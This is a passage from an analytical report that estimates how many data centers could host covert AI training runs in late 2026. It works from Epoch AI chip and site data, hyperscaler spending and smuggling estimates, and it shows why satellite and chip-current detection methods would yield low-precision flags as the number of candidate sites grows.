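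The largest correction may be for additions to existing sites, which raise capacity without raising the number of places to check. Between October 19 and November 5, 2026, Epoch AI's log of changes recorded construction progress at seven sites, with a combined gain of about 750 MW. Only one of the seven, a 118 MW site in Ulanqab, China, was newly operating, and it accounted for 16% of the gain. The rest went to sites that were already running, such as New Carlisle and Abilene. The sample is short, but if the same share held for a year, 19 GW would bring only about 20 new sites.

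Expansions do affect a count of sites above a cut-off. Three of those seven sites grew past 100 MW during the same weeks: Lake Mariner, Meta's site in Aiken (from 69 to 129 MW) and Meta's site in Los Lunas (from 87 to 118 MW). With Ulanqab, that added four sites to the count above 100 MW, although only one of the four had newly opened.

Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for all hardware, which could make its estimate too low, because Google and Amazon design some of their own chips and so avoid paying Nvidia's prices. Google gets its chips, called TPUs, largely through the chip company Broadcom, which shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI lists for Lake Mariner, which runs on TPUs, these chips need about 1.4 GW. Alphabet spent at most $33 billion on servers that quarter, which would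 pay for only 1.3 GW at the standard cost even if it had bought nothing but TPUs. This doesn't prove that TPUs are cheaper, because Alphabet sells some TPU systems to other companies and their cost may not be part of its capex. But it does make 19 GW look like a less reliable ceiling for Google than for Microsoft or Meta.

### What the four companies' spending leaves out

The total covers only four companies, and none of them owns Colossus 2, the largest tracked site. Its owner, SpaceX, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. That would buy at most 2.3 GW, and probably much less, since SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites.

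Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much other large companies add. The 21 hyperscalers it tracks, including Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, spent $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The four largest American spenders accounted for $113 billion of that, or about 80%, if both sources measure capex the same way. At that ratio, all 21 would spend about $920 billion in 2026, enough for at most 24 GW.

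Leases keep more construction spending out of capex. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying for the remaining 80%, so most of the cost won't appear in Meta's capex during construction. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion in leases that had yet to begin and similar obligations.

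Capital spending can be used to count benign candidates, but not to find a covert site, because a government hiding a data center would not publish its budget. Adding more companies to the total would not change this.

### Checking the capacity against chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the total as just over 15 million H100e when the database began. The 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite matches Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 and is now badly out of date.

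Epoch AI has since updated the database, most recently in November 2026, and its published growth rates allow a rough estimate of the newer total. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to about 40 million H100e. Broadcom's 2 million in a single quarter suggests this is the right order of magnitude.

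We can compare the increase of 20 million H100e with capital spending. The new chips would need about 16 GW at the Abilene site's ratio of 0.81 kW per H100e. Five hyperscalers (the four companies and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they bought the same share of the new chips, they added about 11.5 GW. The four companies spent over $515 billion in the same nine months, enough for at most 13.6 GW.

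The two estimates agree, perhaps more closely than they should. Some of the money went to warehouses, ordinary servers and buildings for later years, so one would expect it to have bought much less than 85% of the maximum. Oracle's purchases, cheaper in-house chips and leased buildings could explain the difference. Alternatively, the chip stock may have grown more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

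Dividing the 15.7 GW at tracked sites by the coverage of 46% gives a world total of about 34 GW. This assumes that hardware elsewhere uses as much power per H100e as hardware at tracked sites. The chip stock gives a similar total of about 36 GW, based on 40 million H100e at 0.91 kW each, the average for the five largest sites. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI bases its coverage estimate on the same chip sales data.

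Spending is a more independent check on the coverage. The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was 84% of their spending in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. The third-quarter rate gives roughly $450 billion for 2025. With the $515 billion for 2026, they have spent about $1.2 trillion since the start of 2024, enough to buy at most 32 GW. Hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's 34 GW is 24 GW, well within that limit. If the coverage were only 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the world would have 52 GW and the hyperscalers 37 GW, more than the money could buy. Oracle's spending and leased buildings might close that gap, so 30% coverage is unlikely but not impossible. The largest site counts below all depend on 30% coverage.

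### What the untraced chips imply

Koopmanschap and Barten think some of the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't link to a named company could be in hidden facilities. Of these, 3.36 million belong to "other" owners. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes 18,600 H100e, so that share alone could support 180 such runs at once.

Epoch AI lists four kinds of owners in the "Other" group: neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own models, research organizations such as the American national laboratories, and government-backed projects to build up a country's own AI computing. Companies seem to own most of the government-backed projects. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, had 850 MW of active capacity. If that figure includes cooling, CoreWeave held between 420,000 and 730,000 H100e, depending on the chips, or about an eighth to a fifth of the group's total. Dozens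 of smaller neoclouds account for much of the rest.

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't rule out covert training either, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, regardless of who uses them. The owner's nationality also doesn't show where the chips are, because large American companies often build data centers abroad.

The figures are also too imprecise to reveal one missing cluster. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. An error of 5% in a stock of 20 million H100e is a million H100e, enough for more than 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also counts chips when the chip company delivers them, often to a server manufacturer, and they may take months to reach a data center. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, a delay of one quarter would leave a fifth of all delivered chips not yet running.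 At the current estimate, that would be 8 million H100e in warehouses, factories and unfinished buildings, almost all for ordinary reasons.

Epoch AI's total also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's, and the chips of every Chinese designer except Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these smaller Chinese designers, led by Alibaba and Baidu, have sold about 200,000 H100e.

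China is where the remainder matters most, since owners there already have a reason to hide some chips. ChinaTalk puts the computing available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
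| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A separate ChinaTalk article started from the computing needed to train and run China's models and arrived at almost the same total. The first three rows, which cover the chips inside China, add up to 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the world's 20 million. Using customs records, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of AI computing since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The two estimates share some data because ChinaTalk takes its Huawei and Nvidia figures from Epoch AI.

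The smuggled chips are the best public evidence of AI computing that someone is actively concealing. If nobody used them in smaller groups, they would fill about 45 sites of 10,000 H100e, or 19 to 135 across the interval. Epoch AI's own estimate of smuggling is somewhat higher. But the smugglers are evading American export controls, and a Chinese company that trains models on these chips may not be breaking any rule that an AI agreement would contain. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how useful they are in large clusters. Smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can cross a border without appearing in official sales, which is an obstacle to Koopmanschap and Barten's hope of tracking every new chip.

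### Scaling up the tracked sites

Dividing the 99 tracked sites by the coverage of 46% gives about 215 AI sites worldwide. Epoch AI's interval of 30% to 79% gives a range of 125 to 330. This calculation assumes that untracked sites are as large on average as tracked ones, but Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and expects most of the sites it misses to be below 100 MW. If untracked sites were a third as large, averaging 53 MW, there would be three times as many of them, and the total would be about 450, with a range of 180 to 790.

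Epoch AI lists a site once construction has started, even if no computers are running there, so neither total is limited to sites above a size cut-off. The site in Ulanqab was already on the list when it opened in November. Other listed sites are operating but have not yet reached 100 MW.

Epoch AI's summary doesn't give the number of tracked sites above 100 MW, but it can be estimated from the distribution of site sizes. The five largest sites hold 4.4 GW, more than a quarter of the total, so the typical site must be well below the average of 159 MW. City and company sizes often follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few very large members pull up the average. A log-normal curve with an average of 159 MW and a largest site of about 1,250 MW has a median of 93 MW, which puts about 47 of the 99 sites above 100 MW. The curve predicts one site above 1,000 MW and a fifth-largest site of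 about 530 MW, while Epoch AI lists two sites above 1,000 MW and a fifth-largest of 636 MW. If ten of the 99 sites had not opened yet, the estimate would barely change, because the others would have to be larger to reach the same total.

Applying the same spread of sizes to the 18.4 GW of untracked capacity gives the following calculated counts:

| Assumed average size of untracked sites | All AI sites | Above 10 MW | Above 100 MW |
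|---|---|---|---|
| Same as tracked sites (159 MW) | 215 | 210 | 100 |
| A third as large (53 MW) | 450 | 400 | 90 |
| A tenth as large (16 MW) | 1,260 | 640 | 60 |

The count above 100 MW changes little between the first two rows because smaller untracked sites are more numerous, but a smaller share of them exceeds 100 MW. The count above 10 MW roughly doubles, so it depends heavily on the size of untracked sites, which nobody has measured. The middle row seems the most plausible, given what Epoch AI expects to miss.

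ABI Research's count of 696 neocloud sites gives a similar number. If the "other" owners still hold a sixth of the world's chips, they have about 6.7 million H100e, which need 6 to 10 GW. Spread across the 696 sites, that averages 9 to 14 MW each, so a few hundred may exceed 10 MW.

This method may miss some sites in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds. Chinese chips also need more power for the same work. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kW per H100e, over twice as much as the largest American sites. At that ratio, ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e inside China implies about 3.8 GW, enough for at most 38 sites of 100 MW. The real number of such sites is presumably much smaller, since many Chinese AI centers have only a few megawatts.

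### The combined count

The ranges below for AI sites cover Epoch AI's whole coverage interval and assume that untracked sites are either as large as tracked ones or a third as large. Two sites, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, are above 1,000 MW, but a normal error in the power estimate could move one of them below that cut-off or move Abilene above it.

The table's count of all data centers adds the AI sites to Pilz and Heim's estimates for 2023, when few sites held many AI chips. This leaves out ordinary cloud sites that have opened since then, and it counts a site twice if its owner has filled an older building with AI chips. Pilz and Heim also measured total power, so their figures are slightly too high for a cut-off in IT power. The true number above 10 MW is probably in the upper half of the range, because Synergy's 1,360 hyperscale sites average roughly 53 MW of total power, and with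 the same spread of sizes about 1,100 of them would exceed 10 MW of IT power. A few older cloud campuses might exceed 1,000 MW if analysts counted all of an operator's buildings within 10 km as one site, but no public inventory does this.

High confidence means the count is unlikely to be off by more than a site or two. Medium confidence means it is probably right to within a factor of two, and low confidence means it could be off by more than that.

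| IT power | AI sites | Range | Confidence | All data centers | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 400 | 120–690 | Low | 950 | 450–2,000 | Low |
| Above 100 MW | 95 | 55–155 | Medium | 235 | 165–380 | Medium |
| Above 1,000 MW | 2 | 1–3 | High | 2 | 1–10 | Low |

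## How fast the number of candidate sites is growing

How quickly the late-2026 counts above go out of date depends on what qualifies a site as a candidate. The number of sites above a fixed size, such as 100 MW, rises as companies build. The number that could host the largest training run of the day barely rises, because the largest run grows along with the sites. The number that could train a model with a given dangerous ability probably rises fastest, because better algorithms and chips let smaller sites train such a model.

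### Sites above a fixed size

Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscalers' large data centers is the longest public series. The figures for mid-2023 come from Mission Critical's *AI to Triple Hyperscale Data Center Capacity in 6 Years*, those for the end of 2023 from Synergy's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark* (2024), and the rest from Synergy's later releases. The last column shows how many planned sites Synergy knew of when it published each release.

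| Date | Sites operating | Planned sites |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 926 | 427 |
| End of 2023 | 992 | 440 |
| End of 2024 | 1,136 | 504 |
| September 2025 | 1,297 | 770 |
| End of 2025 | 1,360 | almost 800 |
| August 2026 | not published | 915 |

The number of operating sites rose by 14.5% in 2024 and by about 20% in 2025. Synergy had expected 130 to 140 new sites a year, but the 2025 count rose by 224. Some of that increase may come from the two companies that Synergy added to its list during the year. But in the last quarter of 2025, when the list probably didn't change, the count rose by 63, a pace of about 21% a year. Growth therefore does seem to have sped up, although one quarter is weak evidence.

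The number of sites above 100 MW has probably grown faster than that. Hyperscalers' total capacity grew by 36% in the year to August 2026, according to Synergy, so the average site is getting bigger, and some older sites pass 100 MW by expanding. But Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, noted in 2024 that operators were also opening more small sites close to their customers, which raise the total number of sites without adding candidates.

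The number of large AI sites has grown much faster. By a count from Epoch AI's June 2026 data on record-breaking sites, two had at least 100,000 H100e of computing capacity at the end of May 2025, and 22 did a year later. A site of that size needs roughly 100 MW. The data leave out most data centers that opened before 2024, so these counts exaggerate the growth of AI sites as a whole. Growth at this pace can't last, because another elevenfold rise would take at least 22 GW of new capacity in a year, more than the four biggest spenders could buy with their entire 2026 budgets.

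### Planned sites and cancellations

Synergy Research Group's list of hyperscalers' planned sites more than doubled between April 2024 and August 2026, from 440 to 915. It stood at 770 in December 2025, so it grew by about 19% in the eight months to August 2026. Synergy's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) gives a higher figure of "almost 1,500", but it covers all large data centers, including those of colocation firms and other companies. Comparing that figure with the 770 would wrongly suggest that plans had doubled in seven months.

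Past lists of planned sites give a rough idea of how many get built. In 2024, the increase in operating sites equaled a third of the 440 planned sites listed that spring. In 2025, it equaled 44% of the 504 on the next list. At those ratios, a list of 915 would mean 300 to 400 more operating sites in a year, or growth of about 20% to 27%.

Most of the planned sites are probably below 100 MW. Almost half of the 1,500 are in the United States, where they would add about 45 GW of IT power, or roughly 64 MW each on average.

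For larger projects, the best public list is *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) by Uptime Institute, a firm that certifies data centers. It contains 377 proposals above 100 MW from 2021 to 2025. Developers announced 127 of them in 2025, about twice the yearly average of the previous four years. Their size grew even faster, and the 2025 proposals total 181 GW, or about 1.4 GW each.

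Uptime expects developers to build half of the proposed sites and half of those to reach their planned power, so only a quarter of the planned power would ever be in use. It classifies 48% of the 250 proposals from 2021 to 2024 as uncertain, delayed or stalled, and 3% as canceled. Only 12%, about 30 sites, had a first phase running.

If Uptime is right, these proposals will produce about 190 sites, roughly 160 of them still to come. Those 160 would increase the estimated 235 data centers above 100 MW by about two-thirds. Over three or four years, that is growth of 14% to 19% a year, not counting anything developers have proposed since 2025. Some sites will not reach their planned power, but a site planned at 1.4 GW can fall far short and still pass 100 MW.

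Uptime's list may understate growth in Asia. It has only 17 proposals from 2025 for Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, including China, compared with an average of 24 a year from 2021 to 2024. But Synergy names Shanghai, Jakarta and Johor in Malaysia among its fastest-growing markets. Developers in Asia may announce fewer of their projects.

Local opposition is now stopping many American projects, but estimates of the scale differ widely. Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts at least $260 billion in projects cancelled after sustained opposition in 2026, half of it between July and September (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the same quarter. In the previous quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to the research group Data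 Center Watch (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026). Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

It's also unclear how much capacity the $260 billion in canceled projects represents. At Epoch AI's full cost of $38 billion per GW, it would be 6.8 GW, or 15% of the 45 GW that Synergy expects to be added in the United States. If the announced sums cover only land, buildings and utility connections, at $12 billion per GW, it would be about 22 GW, or nearly half of the expected additions.

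State restrictions could matter more than individual cancellations. Heatmap's total leaves out some projects that moratoriums in Texas and New York have stalled. Hyperscalers' capacity in Texas had grown by 71% in a year, about twice the world average. In Pennsylvania, opposition has halted or delayed more than a quarter of over 90 planned projects (UA.News, *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*). Synergy still expects American capacity to double in three years, or grow about 26% a year, and Dinsdale expects developers to find ways around the obstacles.

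Cancellations slow the growth in candidate sites but don't reduce their number, because opponents usually stop projects before they are built. Some canceled projects will also reappear in places with fewer objections.

Lawful developers often hide their plans too. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, companies keep projects under opaque names for as long as they can. Meta used the name Wildcat LLC, and OpenAI's Stargate project in Texas appeared in a state permit file as "Longhorn Data Center". An analyst looking for hidden sites would come across many of these projects while their owners are still concealing them for ordinary commercial reasons, and the number of such projects will grow as companies build more.

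### Sites that could host the largest run

The largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to a trend that Epoch AI fitted to only ten records. When its researchers repeatedly changed the data at random, within the errors they considered likely, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Colossus 2's estimated capacity at the end of November 2026, 1.475 million H100e, lies almost exactly on the trend line they drew in June. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is slightly slower.

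The record has doubled every ten months in IT power, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Its computing performance has grown faster because chips have improved. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and 2.3 times 1.4 gives performance growth of about 3.2-fold a year.

To stay near the record, an operator would have to more than triple a site's computing every year, and few can. The table uses the same June data to compare the number of large sites with the number that had at least half the capacity of the largest one:

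| Date | Largest site (H100e) | Tracked sites with at least 100,000 H100e | Tracked sites with at least half the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 200,000 | 2 | 2 |
| End of December 2025 | 470,000 | 11 | 5 |
| End of May 2026 | 760,000 | 22 | 5 |

In the first five months of 2026, the number of large sites doubled, while the number close in size to the largest stayed at five. A site can fall behind quickly. Colossus 1 held the record from September 2024 until June 2025, but by the end of May 2026 it had little more than a third of the new record, even though its owner had expanded it in the meantime.

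Developers don't use the whole of the largest site for one run, so more than five sites could host the largest actual run. Astra was trained on chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Nine tracked sites had at least that much capacity at the end of May 2026, up from five at the end of December. Inspectors could plausibly keep a permanent presence at nine sites.

The real number could be larger for three reasons. Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and may have missed a large site abroad. Operators could also link several campuses for one run, although so far they have shown this only below frontier scale. Finally, Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, which gives other operators about a year to catch up. After that, a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana should reach 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100e around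 the start of 2028, and the number of sites close to the largest will probably fall again.

The number of sites above a fixed cut-off of 1,000 MW of IT power should rise from two now to at least five by 2028. The five largest planned sites that Epoch AI lists should each have between about 1,500 and 2,300 MW by then, and they include the two already above the cut-off, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle.

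An agreement that covers only the largest training runs at any given time would keep its list of sites short. But it would stop covering runs of a given size once developers moved on to larger ones, even if the smaller runs could still produce dangerous models.

### Sites that could reach a fixed capability

To prevent anyone from training a model that could help build a biological weapon, governments would need to watch every site that could train one. The smallest site that can do this is shrinking because better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given ability, and better chips reduce the power needed for each FLOP.

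If chips continue to do about 40% more work per watt each year, a site that needs 15 MW for a run today could do the same run with about 11 MW next year. With chip improvements alone, a threshold fixed in FLOP therefore corresponds to smaller sites each year.

How much a smaller minimum size adds to the number of candidates depends on how many small data centers there are for each large one. Pilz and Heim's estimates for 2023 allow a rough calculation. They put about 540 data centers above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Many size distributions roughly follow a power law, in which the number of things above a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. Applied to data centers, it would be

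number of sites above P = 540 × (P / 10)^(−a),

where P is the power in MW and the exponent a determines how steeply the count falls. Since 10 MW is a hundred times 0.1 MW, a is half the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. With 17,300 sites above 0.1 MW, the geometric middle of the range, the ratio is 32 and a is about 0.75. The ends of the range give 0.63 and 0.87.

If the minimum size falls by a factor of f, the number of candidate sites grows by a factor of f^a. With a = 0.75, a threefold fall in the computing needed would multiply the number of sites by 3^0.75, or about 2.3.

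The threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of ability is an assumption, and the true rate is uncertain. One comparison suggests a faster fall. Grok 4, from 2025, took about five times the 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic's co-founder gave as an upper limit for most of the company's 2026 models. If those models are more capable than Grok 4, the computing needed for its level of ability fell more than fivefold in about a year. But Grok 4 may have used more computing than necessary to reach that level, so the comparison probably overstates the rate. The table shows the calculated growth in the number of candidates over a year at different rates of fall.

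| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Growth with a = 0.6 | Growth with a = 0.75 | Growth with a = 0.75 and 40% better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Twofold | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Threefold | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Fivefold | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Even the slower cases are well above the 14% to 20% a year by which the number of hyperscaler sites has grown. New construction adds to these rates: if the number of data centers rises 20% a year, annual growth of 2.3 times becomes almost 2.8 times.

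A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 15 MW with Blackwell chips, and the formula gives about 400 candidate sites at that power. After one year of threefold progress, the run would need 5 MW, with about 900 candidates. After two years, it would need 1.7 MW, with about 2,100 candidates. These figures don't account for better chips or new construction.

The evidence for this formula is weak, however. A power law with two unknowns passes exactly through any two points, so fitting it to two figures doesn't test it. Pilz and Heim's estimate of 140 data centers above 100 MW offers a partial test, and the formula predicts only 96, below the bottom of their interval. Between 10 and 100 MW the count falls more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.59, which is why the table includes 0.6. In that range, threefold progress would almost double the number of candidates. Across Pilz and Heim's intervals for the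 two original counts, a ranges from 0.44 to 0.98, and threefold progress would multiply the candidates by between 1.6 and 2.9.

The formula also counts data centers of every kind. Most small ones belong to ordinary companies and contain few or no AI chips, so the number of small sites that could host a run is lower and may grow at a different rate. Someone who can see only power and cooling has to consider every data center the formula counts, plus lookalikes it leaves out, such as hospitals.

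### Why detection fails before other controls

Koopmanschap and Barten define a method's "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold, in FLOP or facility size, at which the method stops working. An agreement has to prevent forbidden runs on chips that inspectors already monitor, keep new chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and find existing undeclared chips. They ask which of these tasks reaches its breaking point first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

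Monitoring of known chips still works as the threshold falls, because a run that needs fewer chips is no harder to see if inspectors are watching every chip. If the monitoring leaves doubts, the agreement can require the operator to switch the chips off or, in the worst case, to shut down the whole facility. A lower threshold lets more people break the rules, which makes monitoring more expensive, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect the monitoring to stop working.

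Governments can still control new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. Governments could track every chip from the factory or, as a last resort, stop production. A low enough threshold would weaken this control, because a secret factory making simpler chips would become feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers inspectors would have to look for at the same threshold.

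The search for undeclared chips has no similar safeguard. The outward signs fade below about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW, and at 100 H100e the facility fits into a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling outside. Smaller facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so informants and documents become less useful along with satellite images. The number of places to check also grows as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten could only narrow the number of data centers above 1 MW to between 1,325 and 30,000. The formula above gives about 3,000.

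A falling threshold also makes it harder to confine this search to the start of an agreement. Suppose an agreement at first covers only clusters of 10,000 H100e or more. If 3,000 H100e are enough for the same violation a year later, governments have to lower the threshold and find clusters that owners did not previously have to declare. They could avoid repeating the search by registering very small clusters from the start, but that would involve many more owners.

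Koopmanschap and Barten state most of the argument's limits themselves. The breaking point near 10,000 H100e could be too high or too low, since it rests on Clymer's small test and assumes that nobody is disguising the site. They consider only technical feasibility, but legal and commercial objections may block monitoring or chip tracking before technical limits do. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. If those became good enough for a violation, controlling new chips would also be much harder, because far more people own that kind of hardware.

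They also do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, which may be harder to improve than the other controls. One alternative they leave for future work is to slow the threshold's fall, for example by restricting research into more efficient training.

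## What the count and its growth do to the precision of a flag

We can use the combined counts for late 2026 to estimate roughly how often a flag would be right at each size cut-off. We calculated the results in the table from these counts using the method from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1%, and one, three or ten covert sites added to the ordinary ones.

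| Sites searched | Benign sites | False flags | Precision with 1 covert site | With 3 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers above 10 MW | 950 | 9.5 | 9% | 22% | 49% |
| AI sites above 10 MW | 400 | 4 | 18% | 40% | 69% |
| All data centers above 100 MW | 235 | 2.4 | 28% | 53% | 79% |
| AI sites above 100 MW | 95 | 0.95 | 49% | 74% | 90% |
| Sites above 1,000 MW | 2 | 0.02 | 98% | 99% | over 99% |

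If there is one covert site, a flag in a search of all data centers above 10 MW is right about 9% of the time. In a search of AI sites above 100 MW, a flag is right about half the time, only because there are fewer benign sites to flag by mistake. Because the counts are uncertain, the precision could be anywhere from 4% to 17% in the first search and from 37% to 62% in the second.

The 1,000 MW row is included only for completeness. Inspectors could visit both known sites, and ten secret sites of that size would outnumber them five to one.

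Precision is highest in the column for ten covert sites, but an agreement with ten covert sites has already failed. A method with 90% sensitivity would flag all ten only 35% of the time, so it would probably miss at least one.

### Why real flags would probably do worse

The table counts only data centers. An analyst who starts from satellite images of every large building could wrongly flag many more sites. A search of the largest American commercial buildings is expected to produce 490 false flags, so a flag would be correct about 0.2% of the time.

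A sensitivity of 90% is also generous if the cheater is trying to hide. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier programs that recognize training from a chip's electric current or its internal readings. They were 97% and 98% accurate, but they detected as little as 48% and 43% of the training under some disguises they had not learned to recognize. A second test restored the first program to at least 98%. A state might also avoid attention by powering a large site without drawing on the grid, since Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. If a method caught a hidden site only 10% of the time, a flag on an AI site above 100 MW would be right about 10% of the time instead of 49%.

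The table assumes that someone is cheating. If analysts think there is only a 20% chance that any covert site above 100 MW exists, a flag on one of those AI sites is right about 16% of the time.

### Four years of growth

Suppose there are 1,000 benign sites, growing in number by 20% a year (roughly the recent pace for hyperscalers' sites), and one covert site throughout. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half of all flags would be right.

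| Years from now | Benign sites | False flags | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 8.3% | 0.090% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 12 | 7.0% | 0.075% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 14.4 | 5.9% | 0.063% |
| 3 | 1,728 | 17.3 | 5.0% | 0.052% |
| 4 | 2,074 | 20.7 | 4.2% | 0.043% |

Precision halves in four years. To keep it at 8%, the method's developers would have to cut its false-positive rate by a sixth every year.

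Precision falls much faster if the threshold has to keep falling to cover a fixed capability. If the computing needed for that capability falls threefold a year, the number of candidate sites grows 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 sites would become 2,300 in one year, and precision would already be below 4%.

### The false-positive rate an agreement would need

For half of all flags to be right, false flags must equal true flags. With 1,000 benign sites and one covert site that produces an expected 0.9 true flags, the false-positive rate has to be 0.09%, about a tenth of the 1% assumed so far. For nine flags in ten to be right, it has to be 0.01%.

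A shorter list of sites allows a higher false-positive rate at the same precision. At the combined counts, 50% precision requires a false-positive rate of 0.095% for all data centers above 10 MW, 0.23% for AI sites above 10 MW, 0.38% for all data centers above 100 MW, and 0.95% for AI sites above 100 MW.

A developer might well build a method with a false-positive rate of 0.09%, but it would be hard to show that the rate is that low. If a method wrongly flags a share p of benign sites, the chance that it makes no mistake on n of them is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an error-free test on n benign sites shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 0.09%, the developer needs an error-free test on more than 3,300 benign sites, but the world has only about 950 data centers above 10 MW and 235 above 100 MW.

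Raising the cut-off permits a higher false-positive rate, but it doesn't make that rate easier to verify. The permitted rate is 0.9 divided by the number of benign sites, so the required test is always about 3.3 times as large as the population of benign sites. Even testing every benign site with no false positives would guarantee a precision of only 23%, whatever the cut-off. The required test is smaller if there are more covert sites. With ten, testing a third of the benign sites with no false positives would be enough.

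This rule assumes that sites are drawn from an endless supply, which is too pessimistic when analysts will use the method on the same sites they tested. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a proposal for checking satellites for nuclear warheads, models inspections without repeats as drawing balls from an urn without putting them back.

If a method always gives the same verdict on the same site, correct results on 224 of the 235 data centers above 100 MW would give 95% confidence that it flags none of the other 11. But someone would first have to establish by other means that those 224 sites were benign, and inspectors with that much access could visit the remaining 11 instead of using the method.

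*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* also assumes a false-positive rate of zero, which inspectors would achieve in practice with a second inspection for a gamma-ray afterglow. A warhead has a physical signature that an innocent satellite presumably lacks. A forbidden training run has no such signature, since it uses the same chips as a lawful one.

### What the published tests can show

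Clymer's program for finding data centers in satellite images missed all four sites below 10 MW, but four sites are too few to show that satellites fail at that size. A program that finds half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time, so the result rules out only detection rates above 53%, at 95% confidence.

If its perfect score on larger sites came from 20 of them, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. False flags are easier to test for here because any warehouse can serve as a benign example, but the program would also have to search many more buildings. To show 50% precision among the 49,000 largest American commercial buildings, it would need an error-free test on about 163,000 benign buildings. Even then, the test would show only that the program can tell data centers from other buildings, and the program would still flag every ordinary data center.

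Sensors on the chips come closer to telling hidden training from declared work. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference and idling. He trained his monitor only on the operator's declared work, and it flags anything that looks different. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

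One alarm in 8.8 hours is very little evidence about the long-run rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from one alarm every 1.6 hours to one every two weeks. At the observed rate, a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own probe, would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, so a verifier could require many chips to raise an alarm together, but Kimpson's experiment used only one chip and couldn't test this.

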